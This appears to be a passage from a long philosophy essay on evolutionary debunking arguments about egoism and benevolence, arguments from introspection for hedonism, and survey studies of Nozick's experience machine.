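De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that egoists and devoted parents behave in much the same way. To pass on your genes, you normally need to live a long time, find a mate and acquire resources and status, and an egoist wants most of these things anyway. Most parents' lives also go better when their children flourish. Crisp answers that this is true of people who already love their children. Ancestors who cared only about themselves would have had little reason to go through childbirth and years of looking after infants. He thinks a population of complete egoists would have fought itself to extinction, and that universal benevolence might even have worked better, since the people our ancestors were best placed to help were usually their own children.

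I think Crisp and Hooker challenge the debunking argument in the right place, but their objection achieves less than it may seem to, because few people are complete egoists. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014), another critic, agrees that evolution plausibly explains the common belief that we should give priority to our own good and our family's. The debunking argument is therefore stronger against ordinary partiality than against the egoism that Sidgwick could not refute. It threatens Ana's view more if she gives her own good five times the weight of anyone else's than if she gives other people's good no weight at all.

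### Does anything explain benevolence away?

The third premise faces a similar difficulty. The philosopher Folke Tersman has suggested that egoism is an exaggerated form of an evolved bias towards oneself. Crisp replies that benevolence could just as well be an exaggerated form of an evolved concern for others. A utilitarian might say that the cases differ because she extends her concern through reasoning, when she notices that a stranger's pain is like her own and finds no reason to ignore it. But the egoist also uses reasoning to depart from his evolved attitudes when he decides that his affection for his children is no reason to make sacrifices for them.

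Causes other than evolution could also explain why benevolence seems right. Hooker suggests that it may have spread through its association with a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that such an explanation would count against an intuition just as an evolutionary one would.

They also admit that their explanation might be wrong. In a passage from their 2014 book that Schultz quotes, they grant that reasoning may have evolved as a set of separate abilities. Mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, and moral reasoning could be at least as distinct. If so, people could have evolved mathematical ability without any ability to grasp moral truths, which they say would undermine their argument.

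They also support benevolence by arguing that thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions independently arrived at something like it. Crisp thinks they apply the idea too broadly. Their evidence from Judaism and Christianity is the Golden Rule, which is very different from giving every being's welfare equal weight. Sidgwick himself thought the rule badly stated, since a man might want help in sinning and be willing to help others sin in return. Crisp adds that if such loose agreement counts as support, egoists can point out that the same traditions also allow for self-love.

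The first premise is open to a more basic objection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer follow Sidgwick in thinking that understanding a self-evident principle is enough to justify believing it. Crisp says that his belief that 7 + 5 = 12 would be unshaken if someone told him he held it only because his hunter-gatherer ancestors had to share out food. If understanding is enough, the history of a principle doesn't affect whether belief in it is justified, and an egoist can ignore that history as easily as a utilitarian can. Otherwise, benevolence needs further support too. Kahane adds that if reflection alone could show egoism to be mistaken, the appeal to evolution would be unnecessary.

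The best reply is that history matters when two apparently self-evident principles conflict. If two witnesses contradict each other and you learn that someone bribed one of them, you should believe the other, even if you would normally have trusted both. Hooker reads the version of the argument in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's 2014 book in this comparative way. This rule is sensible, but it helps only if we know which principle has the suspect history, and that depends on the disputed second and third premises.

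### The belief that suffering is bad

Kahane is willing to grant that evolution explains partiality and does not explain benevolence, but he objects that the first premise would then discredit too many beliefs. Universal benevolence requires Ana to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what their good consists of. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is empty without a theory of welfare. Yet the belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by evolution. As Street points out, an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits Ana's partiality, it should also discredit her belief that the stranger's pain is bad, and she would then know that his good matters as much as hers without knowing what it consists of.

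Kahane also argues that the two explanations are linked. A tendency to put one's own good first affects behaviour only if one has some view of what that good is. So if natural selection favoured selfish creatures, it must have favoured ones that also wanted to avoid pain. The theories of welfare most likely to survive debunking are those that selection would never have encouraged, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

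De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can explain every theory of welfare, none of them has an advantage, and we can go back to our other reasons for choosing between them. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great, and then discover that they admire him only because of brainwashing. They shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities makes him great, because they have lost their reason to think that he is great at all.

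Reason might confirm that pain is bad, whatever evolution has done to make us think so, but many people say the same about their special duties to their children. Some realists instead assume that pain is bad, and then explain why evolution would have led us to believe it. They point out that we can't show our eyesight to be reliable either without trusting some of what we see. But a parent can similarly assume that she has special duties to her children.

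One could also give up moral realism. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, there is no independent truth that our evolved attitudes could fail to track, and we can go on believing that pain is bad. But this would also allow us to remain partial, and since most people's attitudes are partial, strict impartiality becomes very hard to defend. Kahane suspects that even de Lazari-Radek and Singer would find giving up realism more attractive than keeping it and no longer knowing that suffering is bad.

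A more promising reply for hedonists is that we know pain is bad by feeling it. This would separate the belief that pain is bad from partial beliefs, because nobody can feel that their own children are objectively more important than other people's in the way they can feel a burn. Kahane answers that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is objectively bad, and that it is unclear what perceiving its badness would involve. The argument for hedonism from introspection is meant to show that we can know pain is objectively bad by feeling it. Even if it succeeds, the pain Ana feels is her own, and egoists do not deny that her pain is bad for her.

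### Crisp's second thoughts and the argument from personal identity

In December 2025 Crisp returned to the debate with a short article, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp 2025), which has the same title as the 2012 paper. He had defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in a 2006 book, but he now says he has doubts about the rationality of self-interest. He still thinks that evolution would produce neither pure egoism nor pure benevolence, but the two principles now look different to him on reflection.

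Suppose two acts involve the same injustice and differ only in that one would produce more happiness. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is some reason to choose the act that produces more happiness. Now suppose two outcomes differ only in whether Ana or an equally innocent stranger does better. The egoist says Ana has a reason to prefer the outcome in which she does better. Crisp is more inclined to suspect the influence of evolution here, because the reason rests on who somebody is, which he finds a less secure basis than value. He imagines visiting two planets. Rational beings on the first sacrifice value for no reason, while those on the second willingly sacrifice their own good for others and don't care who benefits. The beings on the first planet seem to him more open to being called irrational.

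This counts against Sidgwick's belief that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness. It is much weaker evidence that Ana would be irrational to keep her 10 units. To show that, we would have to visit a third planet, where everyone favours themselves, and egoists and utilitarians would disagree about what they found there. Crisp's principle about happiness is also weaker than utilitarianism. He says only that there is a reason to produce more happiness, and rights, desert or loyalty to one's family might outweigh that reason.

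His other doubt concerns personal identity. An egoist thinks Ana should care about herself at 80 as much as she cares about herself today, and that she has no reason to care about a stranger for his own sake. This may seem natural if she has a soul, or something like one, that makes her the same person throughout her life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that there is no such thing. On his view, which resembles David Hume's, Ana is the same person over time because her experiences are continuous and connected, for instance by memories and intentions. These connections can be stronger or weaker. If they are all that unites her life, they seem too weak to justify the sharp distinction an egoist draws between her and other people. Parfit wrote that when he came to believe this, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared", and he felt closer to other people.

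The argument also relies on a weakness in egoism that has nothing to do with souls. Sidgwick remarked that people are readier to ask for a proof of utilitarianism than of egoism. But if the egoist asks why he should give up a pleasure so that someone else can have a greater one, we can ask why he should give up a pleasure today to have a greater one in thirty years.

Crisp points out that an egoist can accept Hume's view of the self and still say that rationality requires each of us to make our own connected series of experiences as good as possible. The egoist can give every moment in that series equal weight, while someone who believes in souls could still care less about the distant future. So a theory of personal identity doesn't by itself determine what someone should care about.

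Parfit's argument could also make Ana less prudent without making her more generous. He discusses a young smoker who cares little about the harm he may suffer when he is old. If Ana is only half as connected to herself at 80 as she is to herself tomorrow, she might give her pains at 80 half as much weight as tomorrow's. It doesn't follow that she should care more about strangers, and she could end up caring only about today.

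Crisp has also come to take more seriously a Buddhist view on which there is no lasting self, only moments of consciousness. On this view it is hard to say what egoism means, because there is nobody whose good an egoist could promote, unless each moment has its own momentary self. A utilitarian can still say that a world with more welfare in it is better. But Crisp acknowledges that if there are no selves, there may be no actions or reasons for action either. He is willing to talk about better and worse events instead, partly because he has come to think that free will is incoherent. That would preserve the utilitarian account of what is good, but not the claim that anyone *ought* to maximize it.

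Crisp thinks he should suspend judgment rather than declare that the utilitarians have won, because philosophers as capable as he is still disagree with him. Sidgwick's fourth condition requires much the same. Crisp says that agreement about ethical theory looks as distant now as it did a century ago, and he suggests that philosophers set the dispute aside while they study where moral beliefs and disagreements come from. Egoism seems weaker to him than it did in 2006, but he doesn't think this impression entitles him to believe that it is weaker.

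## The argument from introspection that only pleasure and pain matter

Suppose Ana gives everyone's good equal weight. If she can either give a stranger a pleasant evening or tell him something true and painful about his life, she still has to decide which would benefit him more. Sidgwick meant his argument for hedonism to settle such questions.

### Sidgwick's argument and Moore's reply

Sidgwick argued by elimination. A living body, considered only as matter, is a collection of moving particles, and Sidgwick could see no reason to care for its own sake how they moved. He concluded that if any quality of human life is ultimately desirable, it must be a quality of consciousness. But not all consciousness is desirable, because some of it is painful. Greek philosophers often held that a virtuous life remains good for the person living it even in extreme pain. Sidgwick thought hardly any modern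 thinker would call a martyr's hours under torture desirable in themselves, though the martyr might have a duty to endure them.

That leaves desirable consciousness, which might include more than pleasure. For instance, some people prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction. Sidgwick replied that these people want a certain relation between their minds and the world, rather than a state of mind. If they later discovered that the painful "truth" was false, they would think they had chosen badly. But that discovery could not make their choice a mistake if they had been choosing only between two experiences.

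Sidgwick therefore accepted that people want things other than pleasant experiences. To show that these things are not ultimately good, he asked readers to "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase from Joseph Butler, and consider why truth, freedom or beauty matters. He thought they could justify valuing such things only by the happiness they bring. He added that people generally praise these things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. For example, people admire scientific knowledge most when it proves useful. He thought people resist hedonism because the word "pleasure" suggests its coarser forms, because they confuse hedonism with selfishness, and because those who aim only at happiness tend not to find it.

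Moore rejected both arguments in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). If praise did follow pleasure, this would make pleasure a good sign of value, but other valuable things might simply tend to accompany it. He also thought that Sidgwick had applied the cool-hour test to only one side. Sidgwick imagined contemplating beauty without enjoying it, found nothing of value there, and credited all the value to the enjoyment. But the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts:

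$$V(\text{beauty}) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(\text{beauty with pleasure}) = 10 \ \not\Rightarrow\ V(\text{pleasure}) = 10.$$

Pleasure alone might be worth 1, or nothing. To find out, we have to imagine someone who is conscious of pleasure and nothing else. Moore thought nobody could find this state very desirable, however great the pleasure.

Moore was right about the logic, but his verdict on isolated pleasure relies, as Sidgwick's view did, on the sober judgment of reflective people, and the two got opposite answers. Sidgwick also challenged his opponents to find another principle for weighing truth against beauty, and both against pain, having failed to find one himself. But a pluralist can make these comparisons case by case and deny that they rest on a single principle.

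### Sinhababu's argument from disagreement

Sinhababu concedes that intuition is against hedonism. He tries to show that we shouldn't trust intuition, with an argument that would destroy every moral belief if it had no exception. Sinhababu starts from four premises:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one party is mistaken.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. If error about a topic is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that we formed by reliable processes.
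4. If error about morality is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

It follows from the first two that moral error is widespread, and from all four that we should give up all our moral beliefs.

His most vivid evidence of disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks these deaths should be avenged, and they hardly disturb its happy ending. People have disagreed as deeply about slavery, sex, animals and genocide. Perhaps all cultures agree on a few things, such as that people should provide for their elderly parents. But parents strongly influence what children learn about morality, so they could have produced this agreement whether or not the belief is true.

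If people usually form false moral beliefs, Ana should expect many of hers to be false too, unless she has an unusually good way of forming them. Sinhababu compares this to inferring that he has an appendix. He has never seen his own, but he knows that other people have them.

Widespread moral error counts most heavily against the process that produces most moral beliefs. Suppose half of all moral beliefs are false and intuition produces 90 percent of them. Even if every belief from other sources is false, at least 44 percent of intuitive beliefs must be false too. Reflective equilibrium can't correct this, because it starts from the same judgments. Sinhababu thinks the analysis of moral concepts is reliable, but it only connects moral ideas to each other and can't establish that anything is good.

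However, a process that produced only 1 percent of moral beliefs could be right every time. Sinhababu thinks phenomenal introspection, or attending to one's own experience to learn what it is like, is such a process. Someone who looks at a lemon and attends to the experience can tell that it is bright. He claims that someone who attends to a pleasure can tell that it is good. If so, the fourth premise is false, and one moral belief, that pleasure is good, survives the argument. When people believe their own pleasures are bad, he thinks another process, such as guilt about sex, has overpowered what introspection alone would have led them to believe.

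Many anti-realists would reject the first premise, and Sinhababu assumes that they are wrong. The argument also depends on how we divide up ways of forming beliefs. Sinhababu treats moral intuition as one process, so the errors of people who approved of genocide count against Ana's calm judgment that lying to her husband would be wrong. He admits that nobody has precise criteria for telling processes apart. Someone could treat the calm judgments of informed, disinterested people as a separate, more reliable process, but it would be hard to show that it is more reliable without assuming that those judgments are true.

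### Is pleasure the only good, or the only one we know of?

In his later essay, Sinhababu gives a shorter version, which he calls the Reliability Argument:

- **R1.** The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it generates are true.
- **R2.** Phenomenal introspection is reliable in generating the belief that pleasure is good.
- **R3.** No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs.

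Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. If a process has generated 1,000 beliefs, 954 of them true, and we know nothing else about a belief it generates, we should give that belief a 95.4 percent chance of being true. In R3, "independently" means without needing true moral beliefs as a starting point. Trusting a wise friend's advice isn't independently reliable, because it works only if the friend is already right. Sinhababu defends R3 with the argument from disagreement and with evolutionary debunking. He defends R2 by induction. Galileo's telescope worked for distant things on Earth, which was a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Similarly, introspection is reliable about how loud a sound seems, which Sinhababu thinks is a reason to trust it about pleasure.

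In the earlier paper, Sinhababu said only that hedonists should doubt other values, and R1 to R3 don't support rejecting them. If Ana learns that she came to value knowledge through an unreliable process, she loses her evidence that knowledge is good, but she gains no evidence that it isn't. Suppose she considers ten possible goods besides pleasure and gives each an independent 10 percent chance of being good in itself. The chance that none of them is good is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. So she should doubt each of the ten, but also doubt that pleasure is the only good. At 5 percent each, the chance that none is good rises to about 60 percent, so whether pleasure is *probably* the only good depends on how likely the others seemed before she had any evidence.

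Sinhababu might appeal to simplicity here. Chemists concluded that all water is H₂O without testing all of it, and he thinks we may similarly conclude that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. But then introspection provides only part of the case for hedonism. An agent who cares little for simplicity could accept R1, R2 and R3 and remain unsure about the other values.

### What can we learn by attending to pleasure?

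R2 is hard to assess. When Ana eats chocolate, she can notice that the taste is pleasant, that she likes it and that she wants more. Sinhababu thinks she can also notice that the experience is good, meaning that things are better with it than without it. The philosopher Fred Feldman holds that pleasure is fundamentally an attitude, not a feeling. If he is right, Ana may only be noticing that she is pleased. Sinhababu replies that some experiences have a pleasant tone, whatever we call pleasure, and that we can tell by introspection that this tone is good.

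Sinhababu says that when he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something with a pleasant taste, attends to the experience, and is convinced again. *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell (2022), announced the later essay. Michael St. Jules commented there that tranquilists, who value only the absence of suffering, also introspect but do not come to believe that pleasure is good. St. Jules concluded that either pleasure isn't good or introspection isn't perfectly reliable.

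Sinhababu can accept that introspection is imperfect, since eyesight is too. He can also say that a tranquilist's other beliefs interfere with her introspection, as guilt does. But a tranquilist may enjoy chocolate as much as Ana does and feel no shame about it. They could agree about every detail of how it tastes and feels, and disagree only about whether anyone has a reason to create more such experiences. More careful introspection wouldn't settle that disagreement. By contrast, a person who denied that the lemon looked bright would be describing her experience differently.

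Sinhababu's own treatment of intuition gives us a reason to doubt the induction. Some philosophers defend moral intuition on the grounds that intuition works in mathematics. Sinhababu answers that a source can be reliable on most subjects and worthless on one. We might believe a compulsive gambler about nearly everything except the next spin of the roulette wheel. Introspection may likewise be reliable about loudness but not about value. His best reply to this worry is that disagreement gives us evidence against moral intuition but little or none against introspection. Tranquilists are some evidence against introspection, though there may not be many of them.

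They don't dispute that suffering is bad, so R2 is more secure for pain than for pleasure. But if only the belief about pain survived, the reliability argument would no longer support classical utilitarianism. Ana would have reason to minimize pain, but no reason to create pleasure except as a means of reducing pain.

### From feeling good to being good

Sinhababu has a second argument, the Universality Argument, which is meant to show that the goodness we find in pleasure is moral goodness. In simplified form, its premises are:

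- **U1.** Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings.
- **U2.** Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
- **U3.** Only pleasure makes pleasure accurate for all such beings.

Sinhababu concludes that goodness is pleasure. He treats feelings as a kind of perception, so being delighted by a massacre is an error, like seeing a trapezoid as a triangle. He cites experiments in which bad smells and annoying typography led people to judge unsavory actions more harshly, and takes them to show that feelings cause moral beliefs much as visual experiences cause beliefs about color.

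U3 requires an account of accuracy based on resemblance. A quotation is accurate when it has the same words as the original, "vroom vroom" is accurate to the extent that it sounds like a car, and empathy is accurate when one person feels what the other feels. Sinhababu thinks pleasure and displeasure also represent things by resembling them. Horror is accurate about suffering because both are unpleasant, and hope is accurate about future happiness because both are pleasant. He prefers this account to one on which a feeling represents whatever usually causes it. Different things delight different beings, so the causal account would provide no single standard for all of them.

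But many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. A fuel gauge looks nothing like fuel. Fear seems accurate when a person is near a cliff edge, although the fear doesn't resemble the cliff. Sinhababu could answer that only resemblance provides one moral standard for every possible being. That answer supports U3 only if such a standard exists. Someone who doubts that it does can treat the other accounts' failure to provide one as further grounds for doubt.

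Sharon Hewitt, who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, tries to close the gap by definition. In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), she argues that all positive experiences share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as goodness, and that all negative ones share a quality of badness. She thinks we get our ideas of intrinsic goodness and badness from these feelings, much as we might get the idea of red from seeing red. She treats the identity of goodness and pleasure as a truth about concepts, whereas Sinhababu treats it as a discovery, like the composition of water. As Chappell explains her view, pleasure gives us reasons without any extra ingredient, because its value comes with how it feels.

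Moore objected to such definitions that if "good" just meant "pleasant", it would be as silly to ask whether pleasure is good as to ask whether pleasure is pleasant. Hewitt replies that the question seems sensible because "good" can also mean good all things considered. Ana may know that a third glass of wine would be pleasant and still reasonably ask whether it would be good, given how she will feel in the morning. But a tranquilist asks whether pleasure is good even when it has no bad consequences. Hewitt's definition implies that the tranquilist is confused about what "good" means, but she seems to understand the word and disagree about whether pleasure is good.

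### Carlsmith's dilemma

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we are "directly acquainted" with it, meaning that we know it in some specially immediate way. He argues that this still gives pleasure no advantage over other values.

He illustrates the problem with Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a major discovery and loves her family. She has made it completely clear that she doesn't want to live in an experience machine, which would give her pleasant illusions. Her neighbor Allan, who has become a hedonist, drugs her, puts her in a machine anyway and leaves an android in her place. Her family never notices the difference. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain. Wendell, who lives across the street and can see through walls, is sure that Allan has done something terrible. His main concern is that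 Allan overrode Phoebe's refusal, not whether her life has got worse.

Carlsmith uses this to ask why Wendell should trust his judgment that the pleasure of a hot bath is good but not his judgment about Phoebe. He doesn't offer it as a refutation of hedonism, but answering his question requires saying what sort of property goodness is.

Suppose goodness is non-natural, something beyond what descriptions of the world can capture. Carlsmith counts conscious experience as natural in this sense, even if it isn't physical, so being acquainted with pleasure means being acquainted with another natural thing. On the usual non-naturalist view, goodness has no effects, so if it belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, Wendell's bath would feel the same and he would have the same beliefs about it. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, can agree that the bath *feels* good and that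 Wendell couldn't be wrong about this, while denying that it *is* good.

The hedonist could claim that Wendell is acquainted with the non-natural goodness too. This is much bolder than saying that he knows what his experiences are like, and the comparison with yellow doesn't support it, because brightness is part of how yellow looks. The hedonist could instead say that Wendell knows by rational intuition that pleasure is good. But then he could also know in the same way that Allan wronged Phoebe.

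If goodness is a natural property, it is no longer mysterious how anyone could know about it, but we have to find out which natural property it is. That requires an account of how the word "good" refers to something, and perhaps empirical work to discover what it refers to. Knowing how a bath feels helps with neither. If "good" means "pleasant", as Hewitt thinks, then Wendell is acquainted with goodness in his bath. But that conclusion depends on the definition, and he isn't acquainted with the definition's truth. In Carlsmith's dialogue between them, the hedonist can only offer to send Wendell a PDF that defends the definition.

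The hedonist's best reply is to say that goodness is natural and to stop expecting introspection alone to prove this, just as nobody can tell that water is H₂O by looking at it. On Sinhababu's version, Wendell should keep his belief about the bath because a process with a good record produced it, and doubt his belief about Phoebe because a process with a bad record did. The claim that goodness *is* pleasure is then offered as the simplest explanation of what we reliably know, and no step requires any special acquaintance with value.

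This reply answers much of Carlsmith's objection, but it makes the argument depend even more on R2. Wendell may learn by introspection only that the bath is pleasant, and then judge in the ordinary way that pleasant things are good. If so, both of his beliefs come partly from moral intuition, and the argument from disagreement threatens both. Sinhababu answers that if goodness is pleasure, detecting pleasure is detecting goodness. But he can't use this identity to support R2 and also infer the identity from R2, so he needs independent support for one of them. The universality argument is supposed to provide it, but it depends on the doubtful claim that feelings are accurate about whatever they resemble.

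Carlsmith has some sympathy for a related idea. We seem to know that we are conscious, though it is hard to explain how consciousness fits into the physical world, or how we could know about it if it isn't physical. Perhaps whatever makes this knowledge possible also makes moral knowledge possible. But this wouldn't favor pleasure over other values, since Wendell might know in the same way that it was wrong to override Phoebe's refusal.

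### From one good experience to the greatest total

Even if Ana can tell by introspection that her pleasure is good, she needs several more steps to reach utilitarianism. Sinhababu takes the first by comparing pleasure with color again. If Ana's experience of yellow is bright, so is anyone else's identical experience. Likewise, if her pleasure is good because of how it feels, a stranger's identical pleasure is equally good. He concludes that his argument favors universal hedonism over egoism.

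But that doesn't refute Sidgwick's egoist. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that a duty to relieve pain one doesn't feel is a further premise, and the argument may depend mostly on it. Carlsmith notes that hedonism could lead to an odder form of egoism, in which a person's only aim at each moment is their own pleasure at that moment. Ana can't introspect the stranger's pleasures or the ones she will have next year.

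Adding pains across people is even harder to justify by introspection. Suppose Ana can spare one person a pain of 10, or two people a pain of 6 each. On the utilitarian formula, she should help the two, because their pains total 12. Someone who has felt both pains can say that 10 is worse than 6, but nobody feels the total of 12, so nobody can compare it with the 10 from experience.

Sinhababu agrees that introspection alone doesn't yield beliefs about right action. He derives these from what he considers conceptual truths, such as the claim that an act is better insofar as it helps bring about a better state of affairs. The words "insofar as" leave room for obligations that outweigh good consequences, but he sets such obligations aside because he thinks people come to believe in them by unreliable processes. By the same standard, he would need reliable evidence that we must always bring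 about the *best* outcome. When Sophie saves 999 people instead of 1,000, she still makes the world much better, and neither introspection nor the concept of goodness seems to imply that she acts wrongly.

Hewitt thinks that pursuing anything other than the greatest total balance of good experience over bad would arbitrarily ignore the value of some experiences. This is a reasonable complaint against an egoist, who ignores everyone else's experiences. But prioritarians and average utilitarians count everyone's pleasure and pain too. They disagree with Hewitt about how to combine these experiences, and Ana could attend to her own pleasures and pains for years without learning who is right.

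## The experience machine and other objections to hedonism

Before Ana decides how to add up people's experiences, she needs to know whether anything else matters to how well their lives go. Philosophers who think other things matter usually appeal to imagined cases. Robert Nozick described the most famous one in *The Experience Machine* (1974).

Neuropsychologists offer Ana a place in a tank, with electrodes on her brain. She will feel as if she is writing a great novel and making friends, and she won't know she is in a tank. If she can't think of enough good experiences, she can choose some from a large library. In Nozick's 1974 version she comes out every two years to choose again, and in his 1989 version she can plug in for life. Nozick wanted her to consider only her own good, so he ruled out several other reasons for refusing. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay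 behind. The machine can supply surprises. She should ignore brief distress before going in and compare the machine with an ordinary life, not with a life of torture.

Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just seem to do them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build. He then imagined improved machines. One would make Ana brave and kind before she plugged in, and another would have the same effects on the world that she would have had herself. It still disturbed him that these machines would live her life for her.

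The experience machine is a problem for any theory on which only experiences make a life go well, including hedonism, the best known of these. It also challenges the first step of Sidgwick's argument by elimination, the claim that nothing outside consciousness is ultimately desirable.

### The argument from what people would choose

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what they consider the best argument of this kind. In simplified form:

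1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Most reasonable people would choose reality anyway, even when ignoring their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation of their choice is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good for people in itself.

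So hedonism is probably false. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects that the test assumes that welfare consists of getting what one wants. But Nozick explicitly denied this in 1989, saying that a connection to reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. On his view, people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them but don't make it good.

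Preferences are useful evidence only if people are responding to the feature the case is meant to test. Ana might refuse to plug in because she doesn't trust the machine or because her daughter would miss her, and telling her to ignore these worries may not get rid of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that even a hedonistic utilitarian would normally refuse, since she could do more good by staying outside and persuading two other people to plug in.

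Ana might also refuse simply because the machine would change her life. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) thinks the best explanation for why people turn the machine down is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In experiments he describes, students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10 percent swapped when given the chance. In another study, two groups of electricity customers compared six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6 percent preferred the other group's.

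### Telling people they are already in the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students, about 24 in each group, to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine by mistake. They could return to their real lives, or stay in the machine and forget what they had learned. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

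Only 3 of the 24 people in the prison group chose reality. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022), a student essay, reports that 54 percent of those who knew nothing about their real lives chose reality, as did 50 percent of those with a fortune in Monaco. In a follow-up, De Brigard warned people that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced, and 59 percent chose to stay in the machine.

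If people cared a lot about reality, nearly everyone in the Monaco group should have left. De Brigard concluded that people don't want to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. In a later chapter in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

However, these groups were very small. With 24 people, a result of 54 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it could reflect an even split or a clear majority for reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that De Brigard reversed the bias instead of removing it, because the machine is now the status quo and the bias favours staying in it. Half the participants would still give up everything they knew, which could even suggest that they place some value on reality.

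### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports surveys in which first-year philosophy and marketing students each read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 preferred reality, so about 16 percent accepted the machine.

Another group read about a stranger named Boris, who has just discovered that he spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else. About 55 percent chose the machine.

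In slides for a later study, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks this increase of about 40 points into three steps. Removing distracting features of Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step directly targets status quo bias, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's current life than to their own. So status quo bias probably explains some of the resistance to the machine, but not most of it.

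Some of the remaining resistance to the machine comes from people who don't accept the scenario as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that contradicted its terms, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) tested whether philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes and found evidence that it doesn't. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople imagined the case incorrectly in some way.

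### Friends, family and pills

In 2011, Basil Smith criticized De Brigard's experiments for their small samples and sparse description of the procedure. He also doubted that anyone filling in a survey can think like a person who really faces such a choice. His most important objection was that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses all the friends and family they have known, and it isn't obviously irrational to want to keep them. Smith ran his own version with a more varied group of people in two countries, and stressed that leaving would mean starting their lives over in reality. In his version, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine.

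Weijers followed this up with American adults he recruited online. He offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their loved ones but no real people, and 42 percent thought it best for themselves to accept. Another 101 people read the same story with the added detail that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever the participant decided. In this group, 68 percent thought it best for themselves to accept.

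Hedonists may take this to show that reality has little value to people once nobody they love is in it. But the machine would feel the same in both versions. If people prefer a real daughter to a perfect imitation, they care about something other than how their lives feel. We can't tell from the figures whether they do, because losing one's family also makes life outside the machine lonelier, which would give even someone who cared only about pleasure more reason to plug in.

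In 2018, Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive. The share of participants who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. Someone who takes the pill can still write a real novel and talk to real friends, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a separate thought experiment, about whether feelings should fit a person's situation. The result suggests that many people object to living in an illusion more than to artificial happiness. But nearly half of the participants refused the pill, and since it wouldn't have cut them off from the world, they must have had another reason.

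### What a divided answer shows

Hedonists have used such experiments to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view (Stevenson 2018, *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*). The results undermine the second and third premises of the argument from choice, but they don't support hedonism. If hedonism were true and people could tell what was good for Boris, nearly all of them should have picked the machine, because his life there would be far more enjoyable, but about 45 percent didn't. Weijers concludes that his Boris scenario provides no strong evidence either way.

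The other 55 percent don't have to be hedonists either. Rowland suggests that they may value reality but value a large gain in pleasure more. Suppose Boris would have 90 units of pleasure in the machine and 50 in reality, and contact with reality is worth $r$ units to him. The machine is then better for him whenever $90 > 50 + r$, so whenever $r < 40$. Someone who thinks $r$ is 20 will choose the machine but isn't a hedonist, because hedonists hold that $r$ is zero.

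Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and gave the new story to 81 people online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey did not let participants answer that the two lives are equally good, so the evidence that people value reality may be less overwhelming than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe flaw. Rowland answers that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

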